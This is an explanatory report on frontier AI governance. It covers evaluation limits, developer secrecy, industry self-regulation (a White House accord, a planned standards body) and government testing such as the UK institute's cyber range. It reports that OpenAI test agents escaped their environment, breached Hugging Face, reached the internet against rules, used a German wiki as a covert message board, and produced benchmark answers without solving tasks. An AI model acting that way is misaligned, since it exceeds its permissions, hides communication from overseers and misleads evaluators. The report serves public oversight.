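# Who should shape AI safety: the role of policymakers and civil society in understanding frontier AI systems

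## Frontier AI, and who knows what about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, reason and program, and they increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A few companies build them, and those companies' staff know the most about what the models can do. Legislators, officials, campaigners and voters also make decisions about the risks, mostly with less information and less technical training. People give four main answers to the question of who should shape AI safety: the companies, governments, organised civil society, or ordinary citizens. All four depend on assumptions about what different groups know and how soon they know it.

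The systems that count as frontier AI change over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to train and can then serve many uses. Its examples for March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Eighteen months later that list was well out of date, and Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported the launch of OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6 Astra. For this reason, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of computing power. It also includes agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step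 tasks, using tools, with little human intervention.

Developers are the companies that train frontier models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Policymakers are the legislators, legislative aides, ministers and officials who make public rules or carry them out. Civil society covers organisations that are neither state nor business, such as campaign groups, unions, consumer and professional bodies, and research non-profits. These organisations do quite different jobs. The Midas Project is a watchdog that wants wider disclosure laws, while the non-profit METR tests models and needs developers to give it access. METR is an independent evaluator, which means an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims.

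### What a test shows

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically give the model a set of tasks, some tools and a limit on computation, then count the successes. A success usually shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the model did not do the task with that prompt, those tools and that limit. Somebody else may later get the same model to do it.

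Tests can greatly understate what a model can do. Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, without retraining it. A tester who stopped at the first figure would have reported a weakness that lay mostly in the prompt. Results also depend on how long the model is allowed to reason. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in its July 2026 cybersecurity tests, OpenAI let some models reason at far greater length than its commercial products allow. An outsider who tests the commercial product therefore learns only the minimum the model can do.

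A model can fail a test because the test is flawed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before that July, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, had not been solved by any of the company's models. The models may have been too weak, but the specialists who built ExploitGym had speculated that a few tasks were impossible. Successes can mislead too, because OpenAI's agents found a way to produce ExploitGym answers without solving the tasks. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. So when a developer reports that its model failed a test for a dangerous skill, the result depends partly on how hard the testers tried, which outsiders can rarely check.

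### What only the developer sees

Economists speak of information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows much more than the others. In frontier AI the developer alone can see:

- the models it has not released
- the data it trained them on
- incidents inside its own systems
- the logs of how people use its products

Everyone else sees the public models and their answers, the documents developers choose to publish, and any traces models leave on the open internet. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity in key areas", listing data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models once in use.

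Unreleased models are probably the most serious gap in outside knowledge of frontier AI. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which the public could not use until the following week. Such models can matter before anyone sells them. The breach of Hugging Face, described below, was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An independent evaluator could have studied every OpenAI product on the market that June without finding it.

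### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who know this little must still decide whether to act. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma." AI capabilities can advance quickly, and strong evidence of a risk may arrive only shortly before the harm. Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make some risks impossible to contain.

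Bommasani and colleagues approach the same problem by asking what should count as evidence. They argue that the science of AI is too young for policymakers to wait for the equivalent of randomised trials, as medicine often can. Policymakers should therefore consider modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the history of other technologies, as well as harms already observed. The paper also recommends policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure requirements, third-party testing and systems for reporting adverse events. These policies ease the dilemma. A duty to disclose imposes a fairly small burden if a risk proves small, and it shortens the wait for evidence if the risk proves large. Legislatures would still have to decide when to adopt more burdensome measures.

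A real incident does not settle the argument either. Irwin reported that after the Hugging Face breach, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax".

### Who learned what, and when, in 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into its systems. Since May, other agents with apparent links to OpenAI had been using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. News of the two incidents spread in this order:

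- Months before July: two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible. The public heard of this only on 29 September, from a New York Times report that Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes.
- Late May: a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board on the company's own systems, and agents reaching the internet against the rules.
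- June: DseWiki's moderator began deleting the agents' pages. On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided that the test could go on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant.
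- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- 19 to 21 July: a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. They made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company went public on 21 July.
- 24 July: executives in the AI industry were calling for more detail, as Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported. OpenAI staff gave some on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference.
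- 26 August: OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published 91 pages of their own.
- Late August: researchers from a group called the Nightingale collective, searching the internet for stray agents, found the activity on DseWiki.
- 4 September: the press and the public learned of the wiki from Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Within a week, research groups had counted at least ten more undisclosed sites, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.
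- 10 September: Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October.

Some OpenAI staff knew part of the story for about eight weeks before the company put it together, and outsiders knew parts of it too. Volunteer editors of a wiki in Germany were cleaning up after OpenAI's agents in June. By OpenAI's own account, its executives cannot have known before 20 July that the agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had publicly disclosed the breach four days earlier. A developer has access to the records, but it learns from them only when somebody looks and passes the news upwards.

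Outside investigators depended on that access. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company limited them to a few days on site and a scope of roughly one week, 7 to 13 July. That scope excluded a separate break-in by agents to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. METR received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and called this an excellent precedent. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that the terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. Both judgements seem fair, because the investigators saw far more than outsiders usually do, but only about a week that OpenAI had chosen.

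OpenAI has not said when it found out about the agents' activity on the wiki. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The activity began in mid-May and lasted roughly two months, so OpenAI may have discovered it around mid-July, though this is an inference from web traffic. Reuters also reported that some insiders, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation.

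OpenAI said it stayed silent about the episode because it resembled ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It added that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. Work by Qiao and colleagues gives this defence some support. They define an AI incident by consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property, and 15,000 unwanted edits to a little-used wiki barely qualify. They also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. However, two members of the House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases, which weakens its defence. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The European Commission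 received a report about the wiki under the EU's incident rules but would not say when.

As far as the reporting shows, no senator learned of either incident before newspaper readers could. Hawley's letter came 51 days after OpenAI's public admission. On the day of Hawley's letter, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to the report it had already published. The Senate also contributed to the delay. It was in recess until 14 September, and Irwin found no committee preparing a hearing.

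### The channels between developers and outsiders

Much of this information came out because someone other than OpenAI's management looked for it or decided to disclose it. Speaking out can be awkward. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had later fired safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that three of them had published a letter disputing the company's allegations. The table sets out the main channels and who can open or close each. Debates about AI safety often refer to two kinds of published document. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Embedded evaluators are independent evaluators who work inside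 a developer with nearly the same access as employees.

| Channel | What outsiders can get | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | System cards, safety frameworks, incident reports | The developer, within any legal duty to publish | OpenAI's 37-page report of August 2026 |
| Government testing | Results of a public body's own tests | The government, once it has access | The UK AI Security Institute's report on an Anthropic model that took on fake identities, which Irwin mentions |
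| Embedded evaluators | Internal records and conversations with staff | The developer, by agreement | A brief and partial case: METR and Redwood's days at OpenAI |
| Briefings | Explanations and a chance to ask questions | Whoever convenes them | The private Senate briefing planned for 16 September 2026, with no developer due to speak |
| Consultations | A say on draft policy, alongside developers | The body that writes the draft | The call for comments on the March 2025 draft by Bommasani and colleagues |
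| Lawsuits and subpoenas | Internal documents, under compulsion | Courts, litigants and prosecutors | The Alabama attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI, which Axios reported |
| Whistleblowing | What staff believe the company is ignoring or hiding | The individual employee, at some personal risk | The OpenAI workers who told The New York Times about the early warnings |

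## The case for developers setting the safety rules

Supporters of developer-set safety rules argue that developers should write the technical standards and organise the checks now, because nobody else can do it well enough or soon enough, and that legislatures can turn the results into law later. Hardly anyone who runs a frontier AI company argues in public for permanent self-regulation. In 2026 the companies tried this interim approach through a pledge signed at the White House and a planned standards body of their own.

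### Knowledge, speed, incentives and coordination

Whoever writes a safety test has to know roughly what the newest models can do, and developers see those models first. Testing is also expensive. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an American body to test the most powerful systems before release. According to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), he wrote that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because the body would need world-class engineers and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

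This premise is strong for what models can do but weaker for what harm would follow. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, lists US government assets that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons. A developer can see that its model gives detailed answers about a pathogen, but may need government specialists to tell whether those answers would work. The people in charge of a company also don't always learn what its engineers know, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

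The argument from speed is that rules written by outsiders go out of date before they take effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, the strongest of three serious federal proposals, yet most of its measures would start only after 18 months. But a statute can tell an agency to write standards and keep revising them, instead of naming models or fixing tests itself. The same draft would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The companies have not been especially quick themselves. Hassabis made his proposal in July, and the body that grew out of it was due at the end of the year or early in 2027, which is faster than Congress but still a wait of months.

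Supporters also argue that developers have the most to lose from a visible failure. A company whose model caused a disaster would lose customers, investors and probably its freedom from regulation. Some developers' conduct fits this argument. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

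This is probably the weakest of the four premises. The damage a company does to other people can exceed what the company is worth, which is the most it can lose. The premise also covers only failures that somebody sees. One that stays hidden, as the German wiki episode did until September, does the company little harm. Investors seem forgiving even of the failures they know about. Basu notes that two months after the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) treats this as a choice nobody elected him to make.

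The last premise concerns coordination. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. A company that pauses alone may lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The leading companies at least know one another's position and can talk at short notice. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for a slower pace, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support within days.

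Public support of this kind is easy to give, however, and a company that agrees to slow down still has good reason to check whether its rivals have done so. Companies also have financial reasons not to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They conclude that the companies need a supervisor with authority to stop them. The premise shows that developers have to coordinate, but it leaves open whether they can do so without an authority above them.

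### Where developers ask for law

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The company argued there that elected governments must ultimately determine the rules, and that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. It asked Congress to require developers to:

- test for severe risks and publish their safety frameworks
- hire an independent auditor every year
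- report critical safety incidents
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the files of numbers that make up a trained model
- protect whistleblowers

It also wanted enforceable penalties and no blanket immunity from lawsuits. California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois would be the starting point.

The central request is a mandatory test before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, would examine the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. If CAISI ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. In exchange for the new duties, federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

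The sponsors of the three federal bills disagree with OpenAI on both counts. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. The dispute is therefore more about who makes the final decision to release a model than about whether there should be a law. OpenAI would accept mandatory government examination but keep the release decision for itself.

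The summer's Hugging Face breach exposed another gap in the blueprint, whose duty to report incidents applies to "deployed models". OpenAI had not deployed the research model behind most of the breach, so a law with that wording might not have required the company to report it. A separate proposal for periodic outside assessments covers powerful models in internal use and might have caught the problem, but only if an assessor had looked at the right time.

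Other developers have been vaguer. Amodei signed the White House pledge in September but called it only "a start". Hashim and colleagues mention that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called again for standards in early December. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of an American news report, the White House had considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry first.

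### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai of Google. Musk signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

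Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the promise as four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

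Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The second phrase doesn't fit the text very well, because all four layers operate within each company and no signatory gains the right to inspect another. Each company's auditor works under contract to it and reports to its board. Mascellino describes no duty to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

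The first phrase means that a company breaks no law by ignoring the accord. In practice, it faces embarrassment and the displeasure of an administration that can hurt it in other ways. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also sue companies that deceive consumers. It has long used that power against firms that broke public promises about privacy, and it might try the same with a broken promise about safety. But political pressure depends on what the administration wants, and safety is only part of that. Austin notes that weeks before the signing, Trump had threatened to use "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against AI companies that tried to slow development.

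The accord had no deadlines for two months, until officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and the White House then published some. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on board oversight is softer, as each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

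These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January which companies have named an auditor. The accord's effect is less clear. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, and OpenAI and Anthropic had by then let in embedded evaluators. The accord probably matters most for Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which stayed out of the more ambitious plan that the other three signatories were drawing up.

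### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are that plan's founders. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave its name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight. In mid-October Austin still described the body as under construction. It seems not to have launched by early December, so the year-end target is in doubt and early 2027 is more likely.

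According to 李, SAFA would support third-party tests before a developer releases a model, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. CAISI already runs tests, but some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up. They wanted SAFA to add more, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

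The September plan moves some tasks from the state to the industry. In June, OpenAI wanted CAISI to write the standards for outside assessments and certify the assessors. Under the new plan, a body created by OpenAI and two competitors would accredit auditors. OpenAI can fairly answer that it asked for the public version first and the federal government did not deliver it. Still, a company is in a more comfortable position when it chooses its auditor from a list it helped write than from the government's list.

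Membership is unsettled as well. The organisers did not expect Meta or most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to face evaluation in the first round. They might face it later if their models became capable enough, as judged by benchmarks that SAFA itself would write. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes of METR was among the possible scientific advisers. The organisers had not yet contacted some of these people.

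### How far the FINRA comparison holds

The founders modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a natural model for them because it gets its money and much of its expertise from the industry and still disciplines members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge of securities markets, oversees it.

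| Question | FINRA | SAFA as planned in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | FINRA's staff and board, on which public members outnumber industry members | A working group from the three founding companies; the make-up of a board is unknown |
| Who approves them? | The SEC, for most rules, after public comment | Nobody outside the organisation |
| Must firms join? | Yes: federal law requires it of nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public | No law requires it, and the founders have not fixed the terms of membership |
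| What sanctions exist? | Fines, suspension, expulsion, and bans on individuals | The founders have not set out any |
| Who hears appeals? | An appeals panel within FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | The founders have described no procedure |

The gap on membership is the most serious, because FINRA's sanctions depend on firms needing to be members. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally can't go on serving the public, whereas a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also found no account of what enforcement powers the body would have. Large buyers or insurers could create some of the missing pressure by insisting on SAFA's approval. The federal government could add more through its purchasing. OpenAI's blueprint would bar agencies from using frontier systems that have not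 gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

Austin argues that self-regulation in finance works only because the SEC stands behind it, and that SAFA has no such backstop. A 2024 federal appeals court ruling supports the point. The court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised.

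Defenders of SAFA can reply that private agreement often comes before public authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of banking supervision, which began as an agreement among banks and was later made binding by statute. For FINRA, the law came first. Congress passed the law for self-regulation by brokers in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC the following year. The banking example shows that SAFA could grow into something like FINRA. But Congress would have to act, and a premise of the argument from speed is that this will take too long.

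The three companies could easily remove some of the differences without a new law. They could give people from outside the industry a majority on SAFA's board, publish draft standards for comment and let an independent panel hear appeals. Because none of these steps depends on Congress, its slowness would not explain leaving them all out.

### Smaller rivals

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them" and whose interests they protect.

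The founders' answer on cost is reasonable. If SAFA's tests apply only to the most capable models, the expense falls mainly on the companies that wrote them, and smaller developers pay nothing at first. Their answer on control is weaker, because a rival whose model crossed the threshold in 2028 would have to meet standards that its three largest competitors had drafted around their own products. Open-weight developers have a particular reason to worry. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A standard that relied on monitoring and withdrawal would therefore exclude open-weight models whatever their risk. That might be right for the most dangerous models, but competitors who sell access to closed models are badly placed to make that judgement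 alone.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The legal risk of cooperating on safety depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon carries fairly little risk. Agreeing to delay releases or train smaller models carries much more, because it resembles a classic antitrust offence, in which competitors jointly restrict supply. Of the two, the riskier agreement would address the problem Rosenbacke and colleagues describe.

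The companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to safety coordination, Austin reports. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty, but mainly for sharing threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents, which is the safer kind of cooperation. The accord gives the signatories some comfort, since a president has now approved their regular meetings on standards. Austin calls this something like "a soft antitrust waiver", and adds that it could also serve as a threat. The morning after the signing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed that the agency had been investigating several signatories for weeks. Trump then put Ferguson on the task force that oversees the accord. The administration can therefore choose which cooperation to tolerate, and can prosecute the companies for a joint slowdown it dislikes.

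Even a sincere promise from the White House would only partly protect the companies from antitrust cases. State attorneys general can bring their own, as can private firms, which may recover three times their losses. A competitor that already speaks of a cartel is an obvious candidate to sue. A later administration could also take a different view of meetings held under this one.

Finance has dealt with this problem through public supervision. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange over a decision that the SEC had no power to review. In 1975 it rejected a suit over the exchange's fixed commissions, an open agreement on prices, because the SEC did have power over those. That protection rests on securities law, so SAFA's founders could not rely on it, but Congress could write something similar for AI. A federal supervisor with power to approve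 or reject SAFA's standards would answer Austin's main objection and give the companies much firmer legal ground for agreeing to slow down together.

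## The case for governments testing models themselves

A federal supervisor could hardly approve or reject SAFA's standards if everything it knew about frontier models came from the companies that wrote those standards. Supporters of government testing argue that public bodies should get access to the most capable models before release, employ people who can test them, and tell ministers what the models can do. The UK already has such a body in the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that OpenAI's blueprint would put in charge of examining models before release.

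### What only a state can do

Private evaluators examine a developer's unreleased models by invitation, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. A legislature can instead make access a condition of doing business. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. The United States imposed a weaker requirement in 2023, when President Biden used a Korean War-era law on defence production to order developers to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

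Assessing some risks also requires classified information. A tester without access to classified facts about nuclear weapons may not be able to tell whether a model's answer would help somebody build one. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude in 2024 for this reason. Private evaluators can't give the physicists they hire the security clearances needed to see such information.

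Elected governments are also accountable to voters, who can remove a government that handles AI badly but can't remove a company's board. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". But voters can punish a bad decision only if they hear about it, so a government that tests in secret gives up much of this advantage.

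Britain responded to doubts about whether officials understand the technology well enough by hiring people who do. AISI's early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, hired Paul Christiano, who had once led a research team at OpenAI. Governments can clearly attract some first-rate specialists, but it is less certain that they can attract enough.

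### How a government test works

The two institutes work in broadly similar steps:

1. The institute and the developer make a voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. In Britain the practice goes back to a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading companies accepted that governments should test their models.
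2. The developer opens access. Usually the institute's staff send tasks to the model over a connection, and the weights stay with the developer. Unlike an ordinary customer, the institute can have the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. This lets testers measure the model's underlying ability, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains.
3. The institute's staff run the tests in a computing environment that the institute controls. Early tests of hacking skill set the model separate puzzles. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, described why the institute found these too simple and unrealistic, and moved to cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan an attack and carry it through many steps. The American institute can also draw on other agencies, and in November 2024 it set up a task force with defence, energy and intelligence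 officials.
4. The developer learns what the testers found, often early enough to act. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day.
5. The institute publishes some of its results. AISI has done so for several American models, including GPT-5.5, which dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. CAISI has published detailed evaluations of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which it can download without asking anyone.

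Neither institute has a legal right to demand access to a model. No British statute gives AISI that right, and CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards but has no regulatory powers over developers. If a company refuses access, either institute can test only what the public can use.

Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not let the British institute test a new model before release. Cooperation improved that summer, when Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. By 2026 early access had become fairly normal for the largest American developers, though any of them could still withdraw it.

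### The Zero Energy test

AISI gave its strongest public demonstration so far on 1 December 2026, when it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defence against hacking, reviewed the design.

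Earlier ranges contained a weak route deliberately left for a model to find. Zero Energy had none, so a model had to find a way in that the builders had not put there. The institute gave three OpenAI models the goal of taking administrative control of the network's research systems, but no help in reaching it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
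| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Headlines featured GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took roughly three times as long. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). A true rate far below 78% is unlikely, and even 78% would alarm anyone defending a network.

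Models improved faster than the testers expected. AISI had reported in the spring that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's earlier range, a small and weakly defended network with a planted route. The institute expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but models solved it the first time anyone used it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had never seen models in its ranges do what it called "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses and testing them with tools they had built.

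In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team stated that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. Thesis9 and Zorz (2026) list further caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, not all of which support the same conclusion.

| Test condition | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|
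| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Made success likelier than it would be with the public product |
| Automated defences ran, but no security team watched or responded | Made success easier, and left open whether the models could escape detection |
| A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended | Made success easier, as if an attacker already had a foothold |
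| One Windows protection was off, and security updates dated from before September 2026 | Probably made success easier |
| The models had no internet access | Made success harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No human guided the models, and their budget was limited | Made success harder than it might be for a skilled criminal using the same model |

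A minister who read this could reasonably conclude that an AI model can now take over a small, carefully secured network by itself, for a few hundred dollars, if it starts with a foothold and nobody is watching. That is enough to justify spending more on defence. The NCSC made this point in the title of a post the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

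The minister could not conclude that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra is unsafe without a test of how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. The minister also could not compare OpenAI with its competitors, because the institute had not yet tested their models on the range. The underlying ability still matters for policy because someone who stole the weights would not have to keep the safeguards, and neither would users of an open-weight model with the same ability.

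The test also gave the public an outside check on a developer's own rating. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support the rating. But because OpenAI had already chosen the highest level, AISI could not have found that the rating was too low. Government testing would be worth more when a developer underrates a model's risk, though such a developer has less reason to welcome the testers.

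Timing is another limit. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, and AISI published its report two weeks later. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access to its hacking skills. No law required OpenAI to wait for AISI's findings or act on them.

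### The American framework nobody can read

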